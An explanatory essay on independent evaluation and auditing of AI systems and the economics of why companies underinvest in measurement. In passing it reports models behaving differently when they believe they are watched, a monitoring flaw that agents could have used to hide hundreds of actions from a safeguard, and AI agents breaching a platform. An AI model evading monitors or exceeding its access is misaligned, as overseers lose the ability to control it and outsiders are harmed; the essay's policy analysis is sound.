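# Independent Evaluation and Monitoring of AI Systems as a Public Good, and Who Should Build It

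## What an AI assurance ecosystem consists of

AI assurance is the work of producing and communicating evidence on whether people can trust an AI system, or the organisation behind it, to do what its makers claim. An AI assurance ecosystem consists of the people, tests, data, rules and institutions involved in this work. *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, a white paper from the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, describes the aim as "justified trust", meaning trust with demonstrable grounds, and calls the efforts so far "fragmented and incomplete". Demand for such evidence rose in 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that six large companies signed a White House accord in September and pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected.

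### Basic terms

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent. An audit is broader. The auditor checks a company's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. Monitoring is repeated or continuous observation of AI systems and their effects, including after release. Evaluation and monitoring draw on measurement infrastructure, which consists of shared tests, data, methods, computing power and trained staff. Much of this infrastructure is a public good that anyone can use whether or not they paid for it. Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that an evaluator is competent and independent.

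Authors use "audit" and "assurance" differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows from accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements against its records and assurance also examines how the firm produces those records. Kim and colleagues say an AI audit looks at outcomes, usually after deployment and in search of fault, while assurance covers a system's whole life and aims to improve it. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency, so assurance is not only for the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is about frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the most capable level of the day. It uses "audit" for something close to Kim and colleagues' assurance, an examination of the whole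 organisation that draws on non-public information and that auditors renew as the systems change.

It also matters who does the checking. In first-party checking, a developer tests its own model; in second-party checking, a customer tests a model before buying it; and in third-party checking, the evaluator is outside both organizations. The developer knows the most about the system and gains the most from a good result. The customer wants an accurate answer but usually sees little of the system and has no particular reason to publish what it finds. Kim and colleagues define the third party more loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include another department of the same company, which most people who call for independent checking would not accept as a third party.

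### Standards and threat models

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a dangerous chemical. Before anyone can test this claim, someone has to define it using a standard, which sets out what counts as passing, and a threat model, which describes who might misuse the system, what they already know and where they would get stuck. An answer that is useless to a novice could still help a trained chemist. If nobody has defined the user and the threshold, the developer can choose the ones that suit its model, and no later result can show that the claim was false.

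Several documents cover AI evaluation in general terms. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, outlined a standard for AI testing that left out specific methods because they were changing so quickly. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), completed in July, is the first guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice accept independent external evaluation if they can find qualified assessors.

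Documents of this sort help evaluators work well, but they do not settle how much help with a chemical attack is too much. The White House has drafted a framework for vetting frontier models before release, but as of August it had no plans to publish the framework (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders cannot compare a company's threshold with the government's. Brundage and colleagues found that neither companies nor evaluators typically publish substantive threat models. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a chemical attack might succeed would help an attacker. But it also means the public sees an evaluation's verdict without the threshold or threat model behind it.

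### Test methods and datasets

Once the claim is specified, the evaluator needs a test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example close to the imaginary case. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with a US government centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI). The questions concern "uplift", the help a model adds to what a person already knows. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered around half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. In most cases, the models still answered after recognising that a question had both harmless and harmful uses.

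A result like this is only indirect evidence about the developer's claim, because a model's score on exam questions, good or poor, does not establish how far a novice would get on the task with its help. A more direct test would give the model to one group of novices, give another group only ordinary reference material, and compare how far each gets. That takes more time and money, and it needs careful supervision.

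The test also has to stay secret, or models may learn the answers in training. Scale held its questions back for this reason, and NIST (2026) launched a closed testbed in July where developers can volunteer models for testing on unseen data. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how developers, customers, funders and regulators respond to published scores. In the simulation, hiding test items brought scores closer to what customers experienced on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. The simulation is stylised and meant as a source of hypotheses, but it gives some reason to doubt that hiding questions is enough to make scores accurate.

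The field most lacks tests that are hard and realistic enough. In spring 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR had a suite of 228 tasks, only five of which would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that an Anthropic model had already reached that range, where METR considers its measurements unstable. Models also increasingly notice that they are being tested. An OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. In the imaginary case, a model might therefore refuse to help the evaluator and later help a customer.

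### Access and computing power

The public version of the model will often refuse an evaluator's questions, which doesn't show whether it could answer them. To find out, the evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version, with the refusals removed, and perhaps permission to train the model further on chemistry. Without this access, the claim may hold only until somebody finds a way around the refusals.

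Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. Black-box access, which is what most evaluators get, lets them send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internals, such as its written reasoning. White-box access shows them all of the internals, including the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. "Outside-the-box" access provides related resources, such as training data, source code, logs and helpful-only versions of the model.

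Evaluators are also short of time and computing power. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test one model but got four, according to NPR, and cut the scope of its assessment. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. NTIA, a US government agency, noted in 2024 that the largest companies and some elite universities held most of the computing power. It backed calls for a public research resource that would offer data and computing to outsiders, and the government has launched a pilot. AI companies give METR free use of their products, and METR discloses that this gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them.

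### Evaluators and those who check them

Anyone testing a chemical claim needs to understand both chemistry and language models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are only a few hundred specialised evaluation staff worldwide, in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. They estimate that METR employs between 21 and 50 people and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, about 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute is far larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Commercial firms have begun to enter the field. The consultancy Accenture became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September 2026, which means that its staff work inside the company with continuing access. Without enough evaluators, the hypothetical claim is tested late, or by someone who understands software but not chemistry.

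A government department that reads "independently tested" in a model's documentation still needs an accreditor to judge the tester. Accreditation is probably the least developed part of the assurance chain. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe standards bodies, accreditation hubs and bodies for settling disputes as nascent. They also list the first laws, in California and Connecticut. California enacted a scheme in September 2026 under which a state agency can designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems, if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to use one. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five IVOs. In Europe, the European Commission's AI Office was still asking experts in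 June what independence and qualifications it should require of external evaluators (*Call for participants*, 2026).

Accreditation also needs a way to remove evaluators. Partnership on AI recommends that professional associations vet applicants, investigate complaints and expel members when necessary. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that inspects and disciplines accounting firms. Without such a body, careless and careful evaluators can issue the same certificate, and developers have a reason to hire whichever is cheaper or more lenient.

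### Incident and usage data

Even if the claim passes every test before release, the developer may later update the model or connect it to new tools. Kalkar and colleagues hold that a finding should apply only to the version and setting the evaluator examined, so an update calls for a new review. Users also do things that testers did not anticipate. Some have split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spread them over several accounts, which testing one conversation at a time would miss.

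The best evidence of this is in the developer's own logs, which outsiders seldom see. The public has the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported harms. Brundage and colleagues checked its latest 300 entries against the four kinds of risk they want auditors to cover (misuse, unintended behaviour, security failures and social harms such as emotional dependence). The only entries that didn't fit did not involve frontier systems or did no very significant harm, which gives the categories some support. But the database can include only what somebody noticed and reported, so a case in which a model helped a would-be poisoner might never appear in it. If evaluators never receive usage data, people can keep repeating the claim long after it has stopped being true.

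### The users of results

Evidence matters only if someone acts on it. Regulators may use it to enforce rules, buyers to choose between products, insurers to set prices and courts to decide who is at fault. But they all have limited information. Dave and colleagues point out that regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and rely on public scores, audits, incident reports and the press. Customers are buying a credence good, meaning one whose quality they cannot properly assess. Some insurers exclude AI harms altogether because they lack the data to price them.

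Courts have begun to play a role. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. For the most part, though, a bad finding doesn't have to lead to any particular consequence. An evaluator might show that the model helps with the dangerous chemical, and the developer could release it anyway. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

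### Outside checking in December 2025, and since

Brundage and colleagues surveyed third-party assessment of frontier AI as of December 2025 on seven dimensions: reporting, access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, and (as one dimension) scale and independence. They relied on published sources where they could and otherwise on their own experience. Several of them work for such evaluators, so they have seen arrangements hidden from others but also have an interest in a larger role for outside checking. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence an audit can give, and place the best practice of the time at the lowest level.

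Access has changed the most. In 2025 most evaluators had only black-box access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR employee-level access with a team of six, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. In November OpenAI admitted METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors, but with narrower access than the "employee-like access" its chief executive had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on several grounds and chooses which staff its assessors may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one researcher says that none of the four can read the company's internal messages.

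Reporting has improved less than access. In 2025, system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, often left out methods and sometimes did not name the evaluators. When the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring system in the summer of 2026, they wrote a 61-page report for the company and agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed.

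The same review does make progress on scope, because it examined a safeguard. The survey had found that evaluators mostly examined models and seldom the safeguards and organisation around them. METR and Redwood found, among other things, a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the safeguard.

The survey reported that rigour suffered because evaluators had only weeks or even days for an assessment and a fraction of the developers' resources. There is little evidence that this has changed. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site in total and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Standardisation has progressed somewhat further. In 2025 nearly every evaluation ran under its own confidential contract. Evaluators now have a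 shared list of minimum conditions, but it is voluntary. OpenAI, whose four assessors work under different terms, says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation.

Continuous monitoring barely existed in 2025, when assessments examined systems at a single point in time. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI will cover a much longer period, and METR will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Neither project lets outsiders continuously monitor products already in use.

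Finally, scale and independence were limited in 2025. Participation was voluntary, a few developers accounted for most of it, and evaluators depended on those developers' goodwill. More companies now take part. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the US government test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The six signatories of the September accord have since promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place a month later. But the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An Illinois law will require annual third-party audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Until then,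 the companies mostly decide who checks them and on what terms. Evaluators may also have commercial ties to developers. Accenture, for example, has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's products.

### Who should build the missing parts

There are four main views on who should evaluate and monitor AI systems. The first is that governments should do it themselves, because they can compel access and do not depend on AI companies for business. The second is that governments should set the rules and license private verifiers to do the testing. The third is that the work should build on nonprofits, universities and civil society groups, because they pioneered much of it and have less to gain from a favourable result. The fourth is that the companies should lead, because they know their systems best and can act through voluntary commitments before any law takes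 effect.

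## Why companies underinvest in independent measurement

Independent measurement of AI systems is worth more to society than to any single buyer, so companies that act in their own interest will buy too little of it. Economists usually explain this kind of shortfall with the theory of public goods. The theory accounts for much of what is missing in AI, but companies also neglect measurement that they could easily afford and whose results they could keep to themselves, and that neglect has other causes.

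### Public goods and free-riding

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its modern form in two short papers in 1954 and 1955, building on some 75 years of work by Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes his definition, under which each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". National defence, for example, protects a new resident without protecting the others any less. Richard Musgrave later also asked whether a supplier can keep out people who do not pay. Economists now usually call something a public good only if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude non-payers.

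With bread, each buyer goes on buying until another loaf is worth no more to them than its price. With a public good everybody uses the same unit, so the value of one more unit is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Samuelson's condition is to keep adding to the good until that sum has fallen to the cost of the last unit:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the first person's marginal benefit (what one more unit is worth to that person), n is the number of people, and MC is the marginal cost of the unit. James Buchanan's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* explains that the same rule covers bread, because your loaf is worth nothing to anyone else and the sum has only one nonzero term. For an all-or-nothing good, such as a radio station, the rule is to provide it if its total value to everyone exceeds its cost.

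In an example with invented figures, a shared suite of safety tests would cost $12 million to build. Four frontier developers would gain $2 million each, mainly by finding faults earlier. A thousand businesses that use AI would gain $10,000 each by choosing more suitable models, and the public would avoid $20 million of expected harm.

| Who benefits | Gain for each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 developers | $2 million | $8 million |
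| 1,000 business users | $10,000 | $10 million |
| The public | spread over everyone | $20 million |
| All together | | $38 million |

The suite is worth more than three times its cost, but no single party would pay for it because no company would gain more than $2 million. Even if the four developers pooled their entire expected gains, they would be $4 million short of the cost.

The businesses could make up the difference by paying $4,000 each for a suite worth $10,000 to each of them. But one business's $4,000 hardly affects whether the suite gets built, and each business could use the published tests without paying, so each has a reason to free-ride by leaving the others to pay. If enough businesses do this, nobody builds the suite, and all of them end up worse off than if all had paid.

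The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which people have this incentive. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, contributing is likely to leave the member worse off, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. The thousand businesses meet all three conditions, but the four developers may not, because each can see what the other three are doing and respond to it. David Hume similarly observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, since each knows that the project will fail without him, but that a thousand people cannot. The developers are few enough to agree but do not gain enough to pay, while any group that does gain enough includes hundreds of businesses or the general public.

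Under Samuelson's marginal condition, the suite should grow as long as the combined benefit of each addition exceeds its cost. Suppose tests for one more type of risk would cost $1 million and be worth $400,000 to the developers combined, $300,000 to the businesses and $500,000 to the public. The total benefit is $1.2 million, so the tests should be added. If the next addition also costs $1 million but is worth only $900,000 in total, it should be left out. A developer that counted only its own $100,000 benefit would not pay for either addition.

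In reality nobody has these figures, and the people who could supply them have reasons to mislead. According to Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of Samuelson's work on the subject, Samuelson saw this as the main obstacle to any market or voluntary scheme, because people can hide what a good is worth to them and hope that others will pay. If a government charged each developer according to the benefit it reported, each would report very little. Economists have since designed payment schemes that make honest reporting the best choice, but these schemes are expensive to run. Hammond points out that Samuelson never offered a workable alternative to the market. His theory also leaves open who should operate a public good. A government could, for example, pay a university or a company to build the test suite and then let everyone use it.

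People also free-ride less than the theory implies. In a typical experiment, ten students might each receive €10 and secretly decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each student gets back only 20 cents for every euro they put in, so a purely selfish player would give nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributions usually reach 40% to 60% of the total that would be best for the group, though they decline as the game repeats. AI evaluation looks rather similar. Researchers give away test methods and some companies donate access to their products, but specialised evaluators remain scarce.

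### Sorting the outputs

Evaluators produce other kinds of goods besides public goods. Some of their outputs are private goods, which one party uses up and others can be kept from using. Others are club goods, which many can share but a supplier can reserve for members. Common resources, such as fish stocks, are a fourth type. They are open to all, but each user depletes them.

| Output | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier keep non-payers out? | Type | Most suitable payer |
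|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published test methods | No | No | Public good | Taxpayers, donors or an industry levy |
| Published results | No | No | Public good | Taxpayers, donors or an industry levy |
| Open incident data | No | No | Public good | Taxpayers, donors or an industry levy |
| Members-only safety exchange | Hardly | Yes | Club good | Members, through fees |
| Confidential audit | Yes, it takes up the auditor's time | Yes | Private service | The developer that receives it |
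| Published test questions | Yes, if models learn the answers | No | Common resource | Taxpayers or donors, with controls on use |

Any number of people can use a test's method, but its questions stop being a reliable measure once models have been trained on them. Keeping the questions secret prevents this but makes the test closer to a club good, available only to those given access. The test's maintainers also have to keep writing new questions, so a single grant is a poor way to fund it.

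The sorting shows where a subsidy would help. A developer has a reason to pay for a confidential audit that reveals its own faults, so public money would partly replace what the company would have spent anyway. It has much less reason to fund an open incident database that helps its competitors just as much. Members' fees can fund an exchange in which developers tell one another about newly discovered attacks, but the fees may shut out small companies and academics, and the public learns nothing unless the members choose to publish.

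A good can change from one type to another. Radio broadcasts were once open to anyone with a receiver, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that digital technology has since made it possible to exclude listeners. Law and contracts can likewise restrict who sees an evaluation. METR and Redwood Research's full report on OpenAI's monitoring system was a private service to OpenAI, while the short summary they published was a public good. Publishing the full report unchanged would have made it a public good too.

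Samuelson accepted that most of what governments do is a blend of public and private goods, and blends offer another way to raise money. Dues that ships owed when they used a port often covered the cost of British lighthouses. Nobody could charge a passing ship for seeing the light, but a port could refuse to let a ship dock if it didn't pay. An AI evaluator could likewise sell confidential audits and spend part of the income on open test methods. However, a competitor could use those methods without contributing to them and sell audits for less. A levy on every audit would prevent that, but a government or a disciplined industry body would have to collect it.

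### Harm to outsiders and fear of evidence

A confidential audit has no free-riders, but developers may still buy too little auditing, because much of the harm it could prevent would fall on other people. Economists call an effect on someone outside a transaction an externality. Private goods can create externalities too, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an audit costs $3 million and would reduce a developer's own expected losses by $2 million and everyone else's by $10 million. The total benefit of $12 million is four times the cost, but a developer that counts only its own losses will turn the audit down.

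Liability law can narrow this gap by making developers pay for the harm they cause. It works less well when victims cannot trace the harm to a particular model, or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Outsiders are also badly placed to press for more testing. Brundage and colleagues point out that the people most affected by frontier systems have little ability to scrutinise them or contest the results.

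A company may also avoid a test because it fears the results. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of product information, describes models in which sellers collect less information when they must disclose what they find. A drug company that must report every side effect it discovers might run fewer studies of side effects. An AI developer faces a similar incentive if a regulator or a plaintiff can later obtain its test results. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives other companies' lawyers a new reason to question whether they want a written record. Good results can be unwelcome too, because a developer that publishes an excellent score this year may have to explain the lack of one next year.

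Every company in an industry may prefer not to disclose a risk that all their products share. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette manufacturer wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. A manufacturer that advertised its smaller risk would have reminded customers that all cigarettes were harmful. The developer of a comparatively safe model might also prefer silence if a published comparison would frighten customers away from AI in general.

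This fear has limits, because a company that never looks for faults will sell products that fail, and its customers will notice. Developers therefore have good reasons to test privately for anything that annoys paying users, but weaker reasons to commission an independent, written assessment of rare harms to other people.

### Release races

Testing takes time, and a developer that waits for results may lose customers to one that does not. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two developers are about to release similar models. A month of outside testing would save each $5 million by preventing failures, but a developer that waits while its rival releases would lose $20 million of business.

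| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | gains $5 million | loses $15 million |
| Developer releases now | gains $20 million | gains nothing |

Releasing now is better for the developer in either column. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and gain nothing, though both would have gained $5 million by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like many free-rider problems, but here the companies withhold time as well as money from evaluation. A free test suite would not help if competition kept both companies from pausing to use it.

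The example assumes that customers switch quickly and that testing delays the release. If customers have long contracts, or evaluators can work alongside the developer during training, the developer loses fewer sales by testing. A company may also fear a serious failure more than losing a month's sales. Still, the dilemma helps explain why even well-funded developers have given evaluators so little time.

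### Buyers who cannot judge safety

Better safety work would pay for itself if buyers could recognise it and were willing to pay more for it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed what can happen when buyers cannot recognise quality, using the example of the used-car market, where owners know whether their car is good or bad (a "lemon") but buyers do not.

In the model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. If buyers knew each car's quality and had enough money, every car could be sold to the benefit of both sides. But buyers see only the price. At a price p, owners offer only cars with quality below p, so the average quality is p/2. The average car is then worth 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. If the price is 1, the cars on offer have an average quality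 of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer on average. Lowering the price to 0.75 drives out the better cars, and the average quality falls again. Because this happens at any price, the market disappears.

The market for AI has not disappeared, because buyers can see for themselves whether a model writes usable code, and safety, which they can't readily see, is only one part of what they are paying for. Developers can also choose how much safety work to do, whereas the owner of a used car is stuck with the car. They are therefore likely to compete on speed, price and capability and do less on safety. Akerlof observes that where buyers judge by the average, the returns to good quality "accrue mainly to the entire group". A developer that spends heavily on safeguards raises the reputation of AI companies generally and shares the reward with careless rivals.

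Guarantees, brand names and licences can all counter the problem. Customers disappointed by a brand can retaliate by not buying it again. That works for a model that keeps making mistakes in a company's accounts, but customers cannot learn much from experience about a disaster that may happen once in ten years. Akerlof also warned that the private institutions that emerge to solve the problem tend to be large and can become too powerful. The same could happen if a handful of evaluators end up certifying the whole AI industry.

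### The counter-argument from disclosure

There is a strong argument that the market should solve the lemons problem without outside help. Suppose four developers have models with safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and each can prove its score. If all of them keep quiet, buyers assume the average of 60, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. The three silent models now average 50, so the developer with 70 publishes as well. The remaining two average 40, so the developer with 50 also publishes, and everyone can work out that the last model is the worst.

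Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described it in separate papers in 1981. If they are right, bad companies cannot hide, because their silence reveals that they are bad. A law that forces disclosure would then be unnecessary and waste money. Good companies would even pay for independent checks, because the process starts only if people believe the scores.

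Some historical evidence supports this view. The Chicago Board of Trade began grading wheat in 1848. In 1894 an association of fire insurers set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee and gave makers of good ones a way to stand out. Dranove and Jin also cite evidence that companies in industries that depend more on outside finance disclose more financial information, and that companies that disclose more can borrow and raise capital more cheaply. AI developers need a great deal of outside finance, so they should have a strong incentive to disclose. Several published system cards and admitted outside evaluators before any law required it.

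However, the result holds only if disclosure is cheap and buyers can verify it, pay attention to it, and assume the worst of a company that says nothing. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

If disclosure is burdensome, only companies above a certain quality find it worthwhile, and the rest stay silent. For a large developer, the evaluation fee is probably trivial, and delay and the risk of leaking secrets are the greater burdens. The risk of leaks seems manageable, since Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. These burdens might explain silence from a small start-up, but they don't explain much of the silence from the largest companies. Where they are the only obstacle, economic theory counts against mandatory disclosure, because the total burden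 of forcing every company to disclose would exceed the value of the information to society.

But this counts only the cost of using an existing test. The scores of 90 and 70 in the example are meaningful only because all four developers use the same scale, which somebody had to build. A common scale is a public good, so companies have weak reasons to create one. Disclosure theory takes this measurement infrastructure for granted, which seems to me the most important limit on applying the argument to AI.

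Companies' test results are hard for outsiders to verify. According to Brundage and colleagues, public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, likewise found "systemic opacity" in key areas and no settled industry norms for transparency. Outside certification does not necessarily help. Dranove and Jin describe a study of TRUSTe, which certified websites as trustworthy without checking them very thoroughly. The study found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones.

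Buyers also cannot tell what silence means when sellers may not know their own quality. In the example, buyers can assume the worst of the fourth developer because they know it has a score and is hiding it. A real developer may never have run the test, or may have run one that did not measure the model properly, so a developer with a bad result can hide among those with none. *AI policy without proof is just politics* (2025), a SiliconANGLE opinion piece by the computer scientist Ion Stoica, argues that selective reporting rewards opacity because companies disclose different things. Stoica has an interest in the matter because he chairs LMArena, a company that evaluates models, but buyers still cannot rank four developers that have published results from four different tests.

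Buyers may also overlook what a company doesn't disclose. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, players with private information chose whether to reveal it to another player. They revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Users of AI get very little feedback about rare and serious failures. Large business customers may do better, since they can hire experts and question a developer before signing a contract.

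Salad dressing is a useful comparison because disclosure was cheap and fat content is easy to verify. Before US law required nutrition labels, many producers of fattier dressings left the fat content off. Once they had to print it, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales, so shoppers had evidently not assumed that unlabeled dressings were high in fat. Similarly, Dranove and Jin report that only about half of the American health plans known as HMOs disclosed their quality through the main accreditation body. Some of the others had already given the body their data and told it not to publish them.

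Safety also has many dimensions, but the simple theory assumes only one. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and buyers want different things, a company may keep quiet even if disclosure is free and its product is good. More information can make buyers more sensitive to price, and the resulting competition hurts both the better and the worse company. If one AI model is better at refusing dangerous requests and another is better at protecting customers' data, both developers might prefer to avoid a full comparison.

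Even perfectly attentive buyers would solve only part of the problem, because many of the people at risk are not buyers. A company that wants a model to write advertisements gains little from the model's refusal to help a stranger make a chemical weapon. Disclosure should therefore work better for faults that hurt the customer, such as errors and data leaks, than for misuse that hurts someone else. In the invented example, the public receives $20 million of the $38 million in benefits without buying anything.

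### Returns to public measurement

Evidence from other fields suggests that well-designed public measurement can be very valuable. Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Dranove and Jin report that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by 20%, largely because restaurants and home cooks improved their hygiene rather than because diners switched to cleaner restaurants. In Massachusetts, larger water suppliers that had to mail contamination reports to customers reduced violations by 30% to 44%.

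The benefit to each person can be tiny. One study of health plan ratings for retired US federal employees found that the ratings led only 0.7% of them to change plans. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person whose choice it affected, but only $1.11 when averaged over everyone. Hardly anyone would go to the trouble of buying a rating for $1.11, but Samuelson's sum of the benefits to a million people would be over a million dollars.

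Poorly chosen measures can do harm. After the US government began publishing quality scores for nursing homes, the homes improved only slightly on the reported measures and got worse on the unreported ones. If a public AI test covered chemical weapons but not emotional dependence, developers might similarly shift effort from the second risk to the first.

National measurement institutes are the closest precedent for the shared test suite. Bodies such as NIST in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory in Britain maintain the references that companies use to calibrate their instruments. Without them, each company would have to develop its own references, and buyers and sellers would argue about whose were right. Studies that NIST commissioned in the late 1990s and in 2000 estimated that benefits were about three times the cost for its work on calibrating thermocouples (a kind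 of temperature sensor), about four and a half times for cholesterol measurement, and more than 100 times for reference samples of fuel with a known sulphur content. The last figure is so high because the samples cost little to produce and whole industries relied on them.

NIST had an interest in favourable results, and the estimates depend on guesses about what companies would have done without its help. They are better evidence that shared measurement can bring economic benefits than of how large those benefits would be in AI. How the institutes divide their costs may be more instructive. Taxpayers fund most of the research behind standards that anyone can use, while a laboratory pays a fee to have its own instrument calibrated.

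Sulphur is also much easier to measure than AI safety. The amount in a sample of coal does not depend on whether the coal's owner has seen the test, and a good reference sample stays useful for years. AI models change every few months, so the $12 million for the hypothetical test suite would be a recurring cost, and each new version would be worth building only if it brought at least that much in benefits.

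## The case for governments measuring AI themselves

Governments already track inflation, road traffic and disease, and base decisions on the figures. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark made an early case that governments should track AI in the same way, with their own staff and data. Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge University, and Clark worked at Anthropic, a company that governments would have to measure.

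### The information gap

According to Whittlestone and Clark, companies repeatedly surprised governments by releasing facial recognition, tools for faking videos, and biased image and language systems before officials understood what these products could do. Yet researchers had been working on the underlying techniques for well over a decade, and anyone could have followed their progress in published papers and test scores. Governments mostly relied on convening experts when a problem came up, which was slow. Officials who do not follow a field continuously also may not know when to convene experts or what to ask them.

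They predicted that three things would happen if governments did nothing. Companies would release technology that harmed outsiders, and governments would have no tools to deal with it. Officials would fall further behind, get some unpleasant surprises and pass hurried, badly informed laws. And companies would pay for measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests.

The predicted surprises came in a summer of incidents with AI agents. Members of Congress then proposed at least three bills on testing frontier models between 10 November and 4 December 2026, though it is too early to say whether the bills are badly informed. The prediction about commercial schemes is only partly right, because some of the best-known outside evaluators are nonprofits, although they depend on developers for access.

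### What governments would measure

Whittlestone and Clark propose that governments measure AI systems already in use, research progress, and the maturity of particular technologies, and repeat these measurements so that officials notice changes.

Whittlestone and Clark's main example of measuring systems in use is facial recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that several companies' face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The following year NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems, found significant differences between demographic groups, and published some 1,200 additional pages of technical analysis. Both projects measured systems at a single point in time, but companies keep updating their products, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test continuously and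 publish rankings that buyers could use. Gender Shades had drawn on a dataset and methods that NIST developed earlier, an example of public measurement making later work easier.

Governments would follow research by counting papers, tracking scores on public benchmarks, and estimating how much data and computing power each project used. A sudden rise in papers on AI for hacking, for example, might prompt a government to spend more on cyberdefence before anyone misused the techniques. This works less well when frontier developers don't publish their most important research.

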